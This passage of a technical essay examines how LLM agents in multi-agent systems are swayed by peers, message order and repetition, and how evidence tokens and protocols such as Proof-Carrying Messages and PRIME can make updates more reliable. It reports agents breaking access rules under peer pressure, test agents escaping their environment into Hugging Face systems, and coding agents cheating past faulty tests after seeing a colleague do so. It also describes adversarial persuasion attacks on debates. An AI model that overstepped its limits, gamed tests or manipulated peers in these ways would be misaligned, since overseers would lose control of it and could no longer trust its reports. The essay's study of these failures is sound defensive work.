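In the test of length, a single adversary expanded its argument from one sentence to three paragraphs. For Qwen2.5-14B on stories that contained the answer, the argument grew from about 55 words to about 250, and the representative's accuracy fell from 81.4% to 71.9% on stories about gender and from 91.4% to 81.2% on stories about race. Its accuracy barely changed on stories without the answer. The 7B model lost three to four points on both kinds of story, and neither model lost more than three points on exam or tool questions.

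Five-sentence and one-paragraph arguments had roughly the same number of words and did about equal damage, so layout seems unimportant. The adversary wrote each argument to a requested length, so the longer ones had room for more claims. Padding the one-sentence argument with neutral text would show how much length matters by itself.

To test style, Ko and colleagues used Aristotle's three means of persuasion, telling three adversaries to present themselves as experienced experts (ethos), argue from logic and evidence (logos), or stir the reader's emotions (pathos). None of these styles further lowered the 7B representative's accuracy, and some slightly improved it. The 14B representative lost up to seven points on stories that didn't contain the answer and none on stories that did. On exam questions, the expert and evidence styles lowered its accuracy in every group of subjects.

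The seven-point difference may understate the effect of claimed expertise, because some prompts in the comparison group, which had no assigned style, already asked for an authoritative tone or allowed fake authority. The evidence style changed the content of messages as well as their wording, because it asked for data, facts and references from adversaries that were free to invent them. Removing the rhetoric from such a message would leave any invented statistics in place.

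In these tests, the number of adversaries and the model they ran on usually mattered more than the length or style of their messages. All the altered messages argued for wrong answers, so the results can't show whether a longer or more confident message would have helped a correct peer just as much.

### A persuasive adversary in a debate

A lone adversary had little effect on most of Ko and colleagues' representatives, which read each peer once. *When collaboration fails* (Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues, 2026) tested a lone adversary in a debate, where it could make coherent, confident and misleading arguments over several exchanges. The adversary lowered the system's accuracy by 10% to 40% and raised agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. A debate may be more vulnerable because agents that accept a bad argument can repeat it, so other agents later hear it from several peers.

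Two common ways of improving a model's answers can strengthen such an adversary. In best-of-N selection, a model drafts several responses and a program keeps the highest-scoring one. In retrieval, the model looks up documents to use in its answer. Kraidia and colleagues found that both could make flawed arguments seem more credible, and that retrieval could do so even when the retrieved material was poor. A citation is therefore weak protection unless someone checks that the source supports the claim. Adding agents, adding rounds and using simple defensive prompts did not reliably stop the attack.

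In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) studied a simpler contest in which one agent gives a factual answer, another vigorously defends a falsehood, and a third copy of the same model judges between them. Their measure gives more weight to errors that the judge makes with high confidence, which are the most harmful in a system that sends only doubtful cases to a human.

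Models that reason at length seem harder to persuade and more persuasive. *Disagreements in Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning made models hold their initial beliefs more firmly, and that sharing that reasoning made them much more persuasive to others. Shared reasoning gives a reader more to check but also more text to be swayed by, as with the longer message about 2,491.

### Influence that leaves no trace in the text

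Qwen2.5-14B cited the majority in its answer about the bar fight, but agents often change their views without mentioning it. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) describes 4,400 simulations of small social networks, each with 18 to 42 agents running GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or one of two Gemini 2.5 models. One agent, or two on opposite sides, tried to persuade the others of a view on a policy statement. The rest could post, comment, like and repost for ten rounds.

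After each round, the researchers asked every agent being persuaded how far it agreed with the statement, on a seven-point scale. They used the probability *p*ₖ that the model gave to each option *k* to calculate a score from 0 to 1:

$$b=\sum_{k=1}^{7}p_k\,\frac{k-1}{6}.$$

An agent split evenly between the fourth and fifth options scores 0.58. If it moves entirely to the fifth, its score rises to 0.67, but the shift might never be visible in its posts.

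With a single persuader, 53.4% of the GPT-4o agents ended up on the persuader's side after moving at least 0.10 towards it. Messages that stated a change were much rarer. Of the messages from agents being persuaded, 0.18% announced a reversal, 12.4% softened a position and 0.11% hardened one. By the second or third round, 94% of their messages used a persuasive principle that a persuader had already used, such as an appeal to what others think.

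Some agents had started on the persuader's side and only moved further, so these figures do not mean that half the agents reversed their views without saying so. The set-up may also have discouraged agents from announcing a change, since each agent's prompt described its current stance and gave it little reason to compare that stance with an earlier one.

The simulation also logged which agents saw whose posts. When two persuaders competed, each extra post an agent saw directly from one of them was associated with a small shift towards that persuader, in all four models. Over ten rounds, these shifts added up to between 0.16 and 0.32 on the scale. Posts that other agents passed on had a smaller association, at most about 0.05 over a whole run for the persuader who opposed the statement. With only one persuader, the associations were close to zero and inconsistent. The researchers do not present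 any of these associations as proof of cause. Even so, a monitor that watches only the agents assigned to persuade could miss influence that arrives through others.

### Tracing who changed whose answer

Batra and colleagues looked for causes by altering one part of a debate at a time. Their benchmark has 2,400 questions on knowledge, moral values and harmful requests. For an agent that has answered *X* and reads a peer that answered *Y*, they calculated

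$$m=\log p(Y)-\log p(X),$$

which rises as the agent moves towards its peer. Compared with no message, the peer's final answer alone multiplied the odds of *Y* against *X* by about 1.8. Its reasoning, without the line that stated the final answer, multiplied them by about 3.7. Reasoning usually makes clear which answer it supports, so the second figure is not the effect of reasons alone.

The other two models, like Qwen3.5-9B in the test described earlier, often settled on a new answer before writing any reasoning. When Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer in debate, it had already chosen the new one before reasoning 52.4% of the time, compared with 35.4% when it revised without peers. For Gemma-4-E4B, the figures were 48.5% and 12.6%.

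The early choice is reversible, however. In Qwen3.5-9B, the gap between debate and revision without peers was 43 points. The gap persisted when the researchers inserted neutral filler before the answer, but shrank to 4.6 points when they inserted the model's own reasoning about a different question.

To trace the influence of peers' messages inside the models, Batra and colleagues also blocked attention to those messages. Attention is the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier words. Blocking it removed the messages' entire effect in Llama and Gemma but only 80% of it in Qwen, where most layers carry context forward in another way. A monitor that tracked only attention would therefore miss some of the peers' influence in Qwen.

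Influence between individual agents also reduced what their agreement was worth. If *ρ* is the correlation between agents' correctness, three agents carry as much error-correcting weight as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{3}{1+2\rho}$$

independent voters. On questions where the agents had first disagreed, twelve rounds of debate left the three worth 1.02 to 1.07 voters. Revising for as many rounds without reading one another left them worth 1.70 to 2.10.

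An easier way to trace influence is to count whose reasoning agents credit when they change their answers. *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* did this for three models that diagnosed plant diseases from photographs. When Qwen-VL changed its verdict, it credited GPT-4.1's reasoning 882 times and Grok-4.20's 324 times. Grok was among the less accurate of the three, and it revised its own verdicts in 1.3% of cases. The counts suggest that influence did not follow accuracy, but they include only the influence that agents acknowledged.

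### Arguments that backfire and examples that work

Some of the strongest influence comes from messages that make no argument. *Peer pressure works on AI agents* (Laurmaa, 2026) describes a test of this by Check Point, the security vendor where Laurmaa is an engineer. An agent had to write a financial report that needed a file from a folder its instructions told it not to open. Obeying the rule meant stopping, explaining that it could not get the file, and requesting help. The researchers also scripted updates from ten teammates, which the agent saw on a common message board ahead of every step.

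| What the teammates did | Runs in which the agent opened the folder |
| --- | --- |
| No pressure (baseline for the arguments) | 33% |
| Insisted that the restriction no longer applied | 11% |
| Argued that the benefits outweighed the cost | 9% |
| Asked the agent to return a favour | 17% |
| No change of course (baseline for the main test) | 44% |
| Eight teammates promised to obey, then opened the folder | 98% |

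The arguments made the agent more likely to obey the rule, which it called "categorical" in reply to one of them. But when teammates changed course without giving reasons or asking for anything, the agent almost always followed them. It broke the rule more than 400 times across the experiments and never cited a teammate as a reason.

The effect would probably be smaller in many real settings. Check Point tuned the task so that the agent would start nearly undecided, which leaves room for large swings, and Laurmaa does not name the model. The reversals also showed that opening the folder was possible and that others had judged it acceptable. That may be a reason to ask whether the rule has changed, but it is not permission to break it.

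Agents sometimes mention their peers in messages to each other. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. One had left the others a note that read in part, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A larger study found that programming agents also tended to follow a colleague's example. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026) reports on 17 experiments by Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School, in which agents were told not to cheat their way past a faulty automated test. In one experiment, 94% of agents that saw a colleague's shortcut accepted broke the rule, compared with 4% of those that saw only legitimate work. Models varied widely, and Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted shortcut. In networks of 256 agents,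 warnings from agents that obeyed the rule limited the spread of cheating.

### What a language filter would miss

A developer could place a program between agents that deletes boasts and emotional appeals, or that rewrites every message as a short, neutral summary. This could reduce the losses of up to seven points from style and ten from length that Ko and colleagues measured. Agents would still see the number of peers, and a capable adversary's false argument would still be plausible in plain prose. Neutral wording could even make an invented statistic more convincing, by removing boasts that might have made a reader suspicious.

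Shortening a message can also remove content that the agent could have checked, such as the reason in the longer message about 2,491, which is lost if a summary keeps only the first sentence. But that reason is also what made the wrong answer convincing, so if the summary keeps it, the agent still has to do the last division.

A filter for persuasive language would have done harm in Check Point's experiment, because it would have blocked the arguments, which made the agent more obedient, and let through the plain reports of opening the folder.

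Developers can test a filter by recording each agent's answer before and after it reads a message, then comparing the changes when the same reasons arrive in the original wording and in the filter's rewording. Reading the agents' replies isn't enough, because agents often change their answers without saying so. The test needs correct messages as well as wrong ones, because a filter that weakens every argument equally would block corrections along with errors.

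## The order and repetition of messages

Two agents can read the same messages from the same senders and still end up with different beliefs, because the messages arrived in a different order or because one of them arrived twice. Write *B* for an agent's belief after it reads messages *m*₁ to *m*ₙ. Its update is independent of order if

$$B(m_1,\dots,m_n)=B(m_{\pi(1)},\dots,m_{\pi(n)})$$

for every reordering *π*. It is independent of repetition if receiving any of those messages again changes nothing:

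$$B(m_1,\dots,m_n,m_i)=B(m_1,\dots,m_n).$$

When both conditions hold, the belief depends only on which distinct messages the agent has received.

An agent can meet one condition and fail the other. If it believes the first message it gets and ignores the rest, repeats have no effect, but its belief depends entirely on which message comes first. An agent that adds log-odds gets the same total in any order, but it counts a repeated item twice unless it recognises the repeat. In the earlier news example, an agent that also counted the forwarded copy of the fact-checking report would lower its belief from 0.27 to 0.09, as if a second tool had agreed.

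### Keeping part of the old belief

Order starts to matter when an agent gives its existing belief too little or too much weight. Suppose that with each message it keeps a fraction *r* of its old log-odds and adds the new evidence *e*:

$$L_{\text{new}}=r\,L_{\text{old}}+e.$$

The agent starts at 0, which is a probability of 50%, and receives one item worth +2 and one worth −2.

| *r* | +2 first, then −2 | −2 first, then +2 |
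| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −1 | +1 |
| 1.5 | +1 | −1 |

With *r* = 1 the items cancel in either order. With *r* = 0.5 the later item counts more, which psychologists call recency, and the agent ends at 27% or 73% depending on the order. With *r* = 1.5 the earlier item counts more, which they call primacy. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) summarises classic work by Hogarth and Einhorn showing that people can display either.

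Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, propose that language models update in this way. Let *q*(*y*) be the probability a model gives to answer *y* before a message arrives. After a message that proposes answer *v*, the new probability is

$$p(y)\propto q(y)^{r}\,e^{\varphi(y)},$$

where *φ* is the message's push, which is zero for every answer except *v*. Taking logarithms gives the rule above, with *φ*(*v*) as the new evidence for *v* against any other answer. (Kawada and Kellis write 1 + *a* for *r*.) A model that follows Bayes' rule has *r* = 1.

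They assume that a second message acts on the probabilities the first one left behind. If two messages push the log-odds between the same two answers by *φ*₁ and *φ*₂, the result when message 1 comes first, minus the result when message 2 comes first, is

$$(r-1)(\varphi_1-\varphi_2).$$

For the items in the table and *r* = 0.5, this is −0.5 × 4 = −2, the gap between −1 and +1. So order can matter unless *r* = 1.

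The same theorem covers repetition. From a starting point of 0, *n* copies of a message with push *φ* bring the log-odds to

$$\varphi\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}.$$

With *r* = 0.5, copies of the +2 item take the agent to 2, 3, 3.5 and so on, but never past 4. With *r* = 1, they take it to 2, 4, 6 and so on without limit. Setting *r* to 1 therefore removes the order effect but makes repetition more dangerous, unless something else filters out the copies.

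### Later messages in an arithmetic task

Kawada and Kellis estimated *r* in nine open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. In a typical problem, the model had to work out 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, after a calculator had reported 137. The researchers compared the probabilities the model gave the two answers with and without the report. *r* was between 0.20 and 0.65, so every model gave its own starting opinion less weight than Bayes' rule would.

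They then gave each model two messages in both orders, on 300 problems. The later message had more weight in all nine models, as a value of *r* below 1 implies, but the effect was always weaker than the formula predicted. For each unit of difference between the two messages' pushes, the formula predicted that swapping the order would shift Llama 3.3 70B's log-odds by 0.47 and Qwen3-32B's by 0.91. The measured shifts were 0.44 and 0.08.

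In another test, the models saw the same wrong calculator result up to eight times. The table shows how far the result shifted the log-odds of the wrong answer relative to the right one. The last column applies the formula to the shift from one copy.

| Model | *r* in this test | One copy | Eight copies | Eight copies, predicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 15.5 | 14.9 | 26.3 |
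| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 28.0 | 24.1 | 59.2 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.28 | 22.6 | 28.6 | 31.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.09 | 23.0 | 25.7 | 25.3 |

Seven more copies had no further effect on either Llama model, which suggests that both detected the repetition. This fits Hu and Qu's finding that six identical lines changed fewer answers than one line did. Qwen3-32B's result is weaker evidence of detection, because a model with such a low *r* would barely respond to copies anyway. But in Gemma 4 E4B, the extra copies multiplied the odds of the wrong answer by about 400.

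Verbatim copies are also the easiest to spot. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) cites work by Naphade in which paraphrases of one item could outweigh distinct support.

Kawada and Kellis tested pairs of messages only on arithmetic, a narrow task in which each message gave a number without any reasons and the models had to answer without showing any working. A model's *r* can also vary with the source of the number. Llama 3.1 8B's value was 0.11 when the number came from a tool and 0.51 when a user stated it. The results are good evidence that these models favour the latest number they see, but they don't establish that agents in general favour the latest argument.

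Other tasks show the reverse. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) placed one piece of evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth among neutral filler. In four of the model versions, including both modes of Qwen3, the evidence moved the stated belief furthest when it came first. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) compared a language model with a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for estimating an unknown function from a few measurements. The order of the measurements could change the language model's final state but not the Gaussian process's.

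### Who speaks first in a discussion

In a live discussion, the speaking order also changes what later speakers write. The strongest study of this is *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026). Each team had two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model, and the agents spoke in turn for four rounds. Each agent read everything said so far, so only the first speaker's opening answer was independent. A majority vote on the final answers decided the result. The researchers tested ten pairings of models on 798 multiple-choice questions, once with the stronger agent first and once with it last.

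| | Stronger agent first | Stronger agent last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stronger agent's influence | 79.8% | 58.8% |
| Team accuracy | 68.8% | 66.4% |

Moving the stronger model from last to first raised its influence by 21 points but the team's accuracy by only 2.3 points. Influence is how often the team ended with the stronger model's answer, counting only questions where the two models had disagreed when working alone and the team adopted one of their answers. In either order, the team was more accurate than the stronger model alone, which scored 62.3%.

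These results do not separate the effect of speaking late from the effect of being outnumbered. A stronger agent that speaks last usually faces two agents who have already read each other's answers and may agree, so it could lose some of its influence because it faces a majority. Testing a team of one stronger and one weaker agent would separate the two effects.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, found an advantage for the last position instead. They used Du and colleagues' debate procedure, in which agents first answer independently, and varied only the order in which each agent's prompt listed those answers. Listing the correct answers last raised accuracy by as much as 22.8 points for Qwen2.5-3B on logic and geometry problems, and by 3.2 to 4.0 points for GPT-4o-mini.

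The two findings are compatible. Zhang and colleagues rearranged existing answers, so they measured how an agent weighs the items in a list. Xu and colleagues changed who wrote without reading anyone else's messages, and an early answer could influence every later message. An agent could favour the last item in its prompt and still be at a disadvantage when it speaks last. However, position made almost no difference in Batra and colleagues' test.

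The order of messages can also affect some outcomes and not others. In *CalBench* (2026), where agents negotiate meeting times, speaking first affected how much private information an agent gave away but had no detectable effect on the cost of its schedule.

A developer who knows which agent is strongest can let it speak first. Xu and colleagues also tried having it speak last and telling it to be less agreeable, which raised accuracy by 1.6 points. When they also told the weaker agents to be more agreeable, the strongest agent gained more influence but the team became less accurate, probably because the weaker agents held back useful objections. When nobody knows which agent is right, Zhang and colleagues suggest listing the most common answer last. This improved accuracy in most of their tests, but it gives extra weight to a majority that may be wrong.

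### Sealed first answers

Another remedy is for every agent to record its own answer before it can read anyone else's. The program that passes messages between the agents then reveals all the answers at once. Since no opening answer can copy another, an informational cascade cannot start in that round. The first round of Du and colleagues' debates works this way.

In *The Civilization Framework*, Liu (2026) proposes sealed answers for exchanges between AI assistants that work for different people. The sender splits a message into two layers. The outer layer contains only the question, with enough detail for the receiver to investigate it. The inner layer contains the sender's evidence and conclusion, and it opens only after the receiver has recorded its own conclusion. The receiver then writes down where the two conclusions agree or differ, and why.

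Liu tested part of this idea on Claude Opus 5 with 53 factual questions. The model received a plausible wrong answer, such as a publication date instead of the event's date, either before it started work or after it had sealed an answer.

| Tools available | Adopted the wrong claim, claim first | Adopted the wrong claim, own answer sealed first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web search only | 54.2% | 31.6% |
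| Search, page retrieval and code | 4.2% | 1.4% |

Better tools for checking the claim helped far more than sealing did. When the model could only search, sealing cut adoption of the claim by almost 23 points, but accuracy was just 37.8%, compared with 34.0% when the claim came first. Accuracy differed so little because most of the sealed answers were already wrong. The model gave up only 2 of the 68 correct answers for the claim, and it replaced 64 of the 141 wrong ones with the claim, which was also wrong.

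Liu treats these results as exploratory. The model exceeded its tool-call limit in 15.5% of trials, and the prompts for the two orders differed in length, which could explain some of the gap. The experiment also did not test what happens when a correct claim arrives after a sealed answer. A correct claim that arrived first raised accuracy from 32.5% to 99.5%, but if sealing makes agents defend their own answers, it could also block such corrections.

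Sealing takes more work and time, because every agent has to do the task itself and the group has to wait for the slowest. Liu therefore reserves sealing for important judgments and leaves routine updates unsealed. Sealing also protects only the first answer. After the answers are unsealed, agents still read the messages in some order and may receive the same message more than once.

### Averaging over orders

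A developer can also show an agent the same messages in several orders and average the resulting log-odds. In the example with *r* = 0.5, the average of −1 and +1 is 0, the correct result. But the number of orders grows from 6 for three messages to 120 for five and more than 3.6 million for ten. In practice a developer would have to sample a few orders and accept some remaining dependence on order.

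Even an average over every order can be wrong. Suppose the same agent starts at log-odds of 4, or 98%, and again receives +2 and −2. It ends at 0 in one order and 2 in the other, for an average of 1, or 73%. The evidence cancels out, so it should have stayed at 98%. Averaging removes the effect of order, but the agent still discards part of its earlier belief, and a repeated message still appears twice in every ordering. Averaging also works only for messages that already exist, so in a live discussion the developer would have to rerun the whole conversation for each speaking order.

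A possible alternative is to train the model to depend less on the order of messages. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* added a penalty for this dependence to a model's training. The penalty cut measured sensitivity to order by about 16%, but the model's beliefs drifted more over a long chain of inherited reports.

### Recomputing from distinct items

Both conditions hold exactly if the program between the agents stores the starting log-odds *L*₀ and a set *S* of distinct evidence items, then recomputes the belief after every message:

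$$L=L_0+\sum_{i\in S}e_i.$$

A set has no order, and adding an item it already contains leaves it unchanged. In the news example, the program would find that the forwarded report is already in *S* and leave the belief at 0.27. The evidence values *e*ᵢ must be fixed in advance or depend only on the contents of *S*. If a language model assigns them as messages arrive, order can affect the result again, even if the system accepts only checked evidence.

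The harder problem is deciding what counts as the same item. If every message gets a new identifier, the program treats a forwarded copy as new evidence, and an attacker could replay an old report any number of times. Counting each source only once would discard real evidence whenever a source makes several separate observations.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, measured that loss. In their test, two sources each gave three reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact, and each report was right 65% of the time. The researchers varied how strongly the errors within a source were linked. The table shows how much evidence three matching reports from one source provide.

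| Correlation between a source's reports | Equivalent number of independent reports | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (separate errors) | 3.0 | 6.4 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 1 (copies) | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Counting each source once gives a likelihood ratio of 1.9 in every row, which is correct only for pure copies. Shao and colleagues told models to count this way. When errors were separate, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly, and their answers went from close to the exact probability to about 21 percentage points off in a typical case. Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse when errors were separate, but better when the reports were copies.

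Identifiers should therefore belong to observations rather than to messages or sources. Two runs of a noisy test are two items even if the same tool produced both, and a forwarded result is still one item no matter how many agents send it. When observations share some of their errors, the program has to weigh them jointly, as in the middle rows of the table. The models in this experiment could weigh them jointly because the prompt stated how closely the reports were related, which nobody knows in most real systems.

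### When a later report should win

Sometimes a later report deserves more weight because of what it contains. Suppose a sensor reading counts as +2, and a technician then reports that the sensor was broken and that a working one gives a reading that counts as −2. The total should be −2, because the first reading no longer counts as evidence. Adding both readings would give 0, which treats the broken sensor as if it worked.

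The program can handle a correction without depending on message order if the correction names the item it replaces. The program then drops that item from the set and reaches −2, even if the correction arrives before the faulty reading. Without that link, the program would have to guess from arrival times which reading is current, and it could mistake a delayed copy of the old reading for the latest one.

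Facts can also change between reports. An observation from an hour ago that a server was down is weaker evidence of its current state than one from a minute ago, even if both were accurate. In such cases the program should give older evidence less weight, much as it does when *r* is below 1, but the weight should fall with the time since each observation, not with the number of messages received since. The program therefore needs the time of each observation, which agents should leave unchanged when they forward a message.

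Liu points out that order also has a proper role in agreements, because an offer has to come before its acceptance. And if two agents give the same unusual answer, their timestamps can show which of them could have copied the other. This is evidence about whether the answers are independent, but coming first doesn't make an answer more likely to be right.

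## What makes evidence admissible

A program that recomputes a belief from a set of evidence needs a rule for what may enter the set. Suppose an agent has to decide whether the code that issues refunds works, and a peer reports that all the tests passed. The report could mislead the agent in five ways.

| Question | How the test report could fail |
| --- | --- |
| Is it authentic? | The peer wrote the report itself and ran no tests |
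| Does it bear on this claim? | The tests covered a different part of the code |
| Is it current? | Someone changed the code after the tests |
| Is it new to the reader? | The agent has already counted this report, and the peer is forwarding a copy |
| Is it true? | The test program has a bug and reports success when a test fails |

A digital signature establishes only authenticity, meaning that the holder of a particular key signed exactly this text. A validly signed report from the test program could still be false, outdated, about the wrong code, or one the agent has already counted. The signature does protect details that other checks rely on, such as the time of the tests, because altering them would invalidate it.

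A program can check authenticity, relevance, currency and novelty, at least roughly, before it admits a report. It usually can't check truth, because if it could already determine whether the code worked, the report would be unnecessary. Admissible evidence can therefore be false, and the likelihood ratio should account for that risk, as it did for the fallible fact-checking tool in the earlier news example. Alqithami likewise does not class an authentic but false tool result as a forgery, because the signature check worked correctly and the error is in the tool's output.

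### The parts of an evidence token

An evidence token packages an item so that a router can run these checks. Alqithami's basic format has a type, content, origin, time and signature, and a separate check ties the token to the current task. For the test report, the parts might be:

| Part | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Type | Tool result |
| Content | The test command and its output, "all tests passed" |
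| Origin | The company's test program |
| Time | 14:05 |
| Task | Refund code, version 7 |
| Signature | The test program's signature on everything above |

A token issued at time *s* is current at time *t* if

$$0 \le t-s \le \Delta,$$

where Δ is the greatest age the system accepts. If Δ is ten minutes, the router can use this report until 14:15, and it rejects any token dated in the future. An age limit is a crude test, because someone could change the code at 14:06. Naming the exact version of the code is safer.

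The same token may be new to one agent and old to another, so no field can record novelty. The router has to track which observations each agent's belief already includes.

Alqithami describes three kinds of token:

| Kind | What it records | What the router can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool result | The tool, its input and its output | The signature and, for some tools, whether a second run gives the same output |
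| Retrieved passage | The source and the exact text | Whether the source is on an approved list and the text is unchanged |
| Checker's judgment | A claim, a passage, a verdict and the checker's confidence | Whether the approved version of the checker judged this claim against this passage |

A fixed rule can often determine whether a tool's output supports an answer, but a passage is ordinary prose, so something has to interpret it. In Alqithami's design, a program first turns the answer into a sentence. A language model then labels the passage as supporting the sentence, contradicting it or neither, and the label counts only if the model's confidence is above a set threshold. The signature authenticates the label, but the label is still a model's opinion. Keeping the same version of the model makes that opinion repeatable but not necessarily correct.

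Logs of what an agent read can't replace such a judgment. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, distinguishes what influenced a conclusion from what supports it. For example, a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it.

### Records the sender cannot write

*PCM* (Ghosh, October 2026) proposes Proof-Carrying Messages, a protocol in which agents attach evidence to their claims. In the main example, agent A asks agent B to refund $120 on order 81. Agent A claims that a person named Alice approved refunds of up to $200 for this order, that the refund tests passed, and that it fetched the order from the company's server.

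Agent B could verify A's signature, but that would only prove that A sent the message. If a malicious web page has taken control of A, or A has mistaken a failed tool call for a success, A will sign the false claim with its own key. B needs a record from someone other than A. The protocol provides one in four steps:

1. Agent A sends every tool call through a separate service, the signer, which holds all the keys. The signer records each call in a log that A cannot write to.
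2. When a call needs approval, the signer asks Alice and records the request and the answer. For calls whose results matter, another program runs the tool and reports the result directly to the signer.
3. Agent A writes its message and attaches the relevant records, with short mathematical proofs that they are in the log. The signer then signs the whole message.
4. Agent B checks the signature, the proofs and the records, and marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed.

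If A attaches only its own report that the tests passed, B marks the claim unproven and can treat it as A's statement, but not as established fact. If A alters a record, the claim fails and B rejects the message. B also rejects a request for $500, because the message includes the $200 limit on Alice's approval.

Much of the protocol deals with relevance. Agents choose the names of their own tool calls, so A could give the name "refund-81-approved" to a harmless request to read a file, get Alice to approve it, and present the approval as permission for a refund. B therefore checks what Alice was asked, and can require that her approval covers the exact refund requested. An early version left the receiver to compare the approval with the request, and a receiver that relied on the overall verdict accepted an approval for $5 as permission for a $50 refund.

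Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages from real runs, 712 of them false.

| What the receiver checks | False messages accepted, out of 712 |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 712 |
| The message's signature only | 643 |
| Three existing protocols combined | 365 |
| Proof-Carrying Messages | 10 |

All 10 were stale, meaning their evidence was real but a later event had undone it. The receiver rejected 626 of the other false messages and marked 76 as unproven. Of 83 honest messages, it accepted 69, marked 12 as unproven and wrongly rejected 2. Ghosh designed both the protocol and the lies, and simulated the existing protocols from their specifications, so the comparison may favour the new one. The test also assumed an honest signer, but anyone who controls the signer can fabricate every record.

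Even a proven claim can establish less than it seems to. "The tests passed" means only that a particular command finished without an error, and an agent that can edit the test settings could make that command run no tests.

### Deciding in advance what justifies a conclusion

The evidence in a Proof-Carrying Message shows that an event happened. A system also needs rules for which events justify which conclusions, and an agent that can choose those rules after seeing the evidence may lower its standards. *PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) fixes the rules before the agent sees the evidence.

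Suppose a company investigates a report of a software flaw only if the report has a description. The report must also have either a link to a published security notice, or both a severity rating and a security notice that a curator has reviewed. An agent that finds the curator's review missing could wrongly accept the report anyway, or it could give up without checking for the link.

PRIME stores the accepted combinations of checks, called evidence routes, before anyone looks at the report. A program separate from the agent records each check as true, false or not yet known, and blocks any conclusion that lacks a complete route. It also directs the agent to checks that could still complete a route. In the example, it prevents acceptance and suggests looking for the link. If the agent stops early, the program can run the remaining checks itself.

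Khosravi and Huo tested this on 480 tasks built from public records, with Qwen2.5-32B as the agent. Stronger conclusions score higher if the records support them, and the highest possible score on these tasks was 59.2.

| System | Unjustified conclusions | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent that sees the routes and its own check results | 26.7% | 38.0 |
| PRIME, refusal only | 0% | 30.1 |
| PRIME, with suggested checks | 0% | 45.5 |
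| PRIME, also running the remaining checks | 0% | 59.2 |

Showing an agent the rules was not enough to make it follow them. The agent without PRIME drew 67 conclusions even though its own record showed a failed check on every route to them. An agent that saw neither the requirements nor such a record had a lower rate of unjustified conclusions, 13.0%, but reached conclusions much less often.

The zeros follow from the design of the test. Khosravi and Huo prove that, if the program works as intended,

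$$P(\text{unjustified conclusion}) \le P(\text{wrong rules}) + P(\text{wrong check result}).$$

Both terms on the right were zero here. The scorer used the same rules as PRIME, and every check was an exact lookup in a record. The researchers also made some routes fail on purpose, so 26.7% is not an estimate of how often agents go wrong on ordinary records.

In a separate test of 240 tasks, a language model judged some of the evidence from text. PRIME reported unjustified conclusions on 4.6% of the tasks and an agent without PRIME did so on 4.2%, so PRIME gave no protection against wrong judgments. Requiring a second judgment to agree with the first cut the rate to 0.8% but lowered the score from 57.5 to 55.1.

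The agents in PRIME worked alone, so these tests do not measure resistance to peers. Its gate would still stop a peer from persuading an agent to adopt a looser standard partway through a review, because neither the peer nor the agent can change the routes.

### Irrelevant citations, experts and tools

A real citation can be irrelevant. Suppose a peer claims that a drug prevents strokes in people over 70, and cites a genuine trial in people in their thirties. The source and the text pass every check, so the system has to judge whether the passage supports the claim. "Neither" is probably the right label, but the trial may still be weak evidence. If its likelihood ratio is 1.2, ignoring it has little effect. But ten independent trials of that strength have a combined ratio of about 6.2, so a system that labels each passage separately can miss a strong case built from weak evidence.

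An expert's unsupported claim is a different kind of evidence. In an example from the essay *Argument Screens Off Authority*, a listener assigns 90% probability to a surprising claim about rocks from a famous geologist, but 10% to an equally surprising claim from a teenager with a long arrest record. A signature can prove that the geologist made the claim, but to count it as evidence about rocks, a router also needs a graded record of the geologist's past claims, as with any peer's reputation. If the expert gives reasons, the speaker's standing should matter less the better the listener can check the argument, as the essay's title suggests.

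Some tool results can't be reproduced, such as yesterday's sensor reading. Their value depends on who ran the tool and how. *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (Easwaran, 2009) discusses a clear case, a fast test for prime numbers called Miller–Rabin. The test picks a smaller number at random and does a calculation with it. A prime always passes, and any other number fails at least three quarters of the time. Ten passes therefore multiply the odds that a number is prime by at least 4¹⁰, just over a million.

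That holds only if the choices were random. 2,047 is composite (23 × 89), but it passes the test with 242 of the 2,046 smaller numbers. A dishonest peer could choose ten of those and truthfully report ten passes. The same report could count for a factor of a million or almost nothing, and the calculations alone don't show which. An agent that can run the test should choose its own numbers. Otherwise it needs a record of how someone outside the peer's control chose them.

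### A proof that contains no new data

In the earlier example, an agent's peer had tried every prime up to 43 and concluded that 2,491 was prime. Another peer now writes "47 × 53 = 2,491". The message has no tool output, source or signature, and it adds no facts about the world. The agent should still change its answer, because it can check the multiplication itself.

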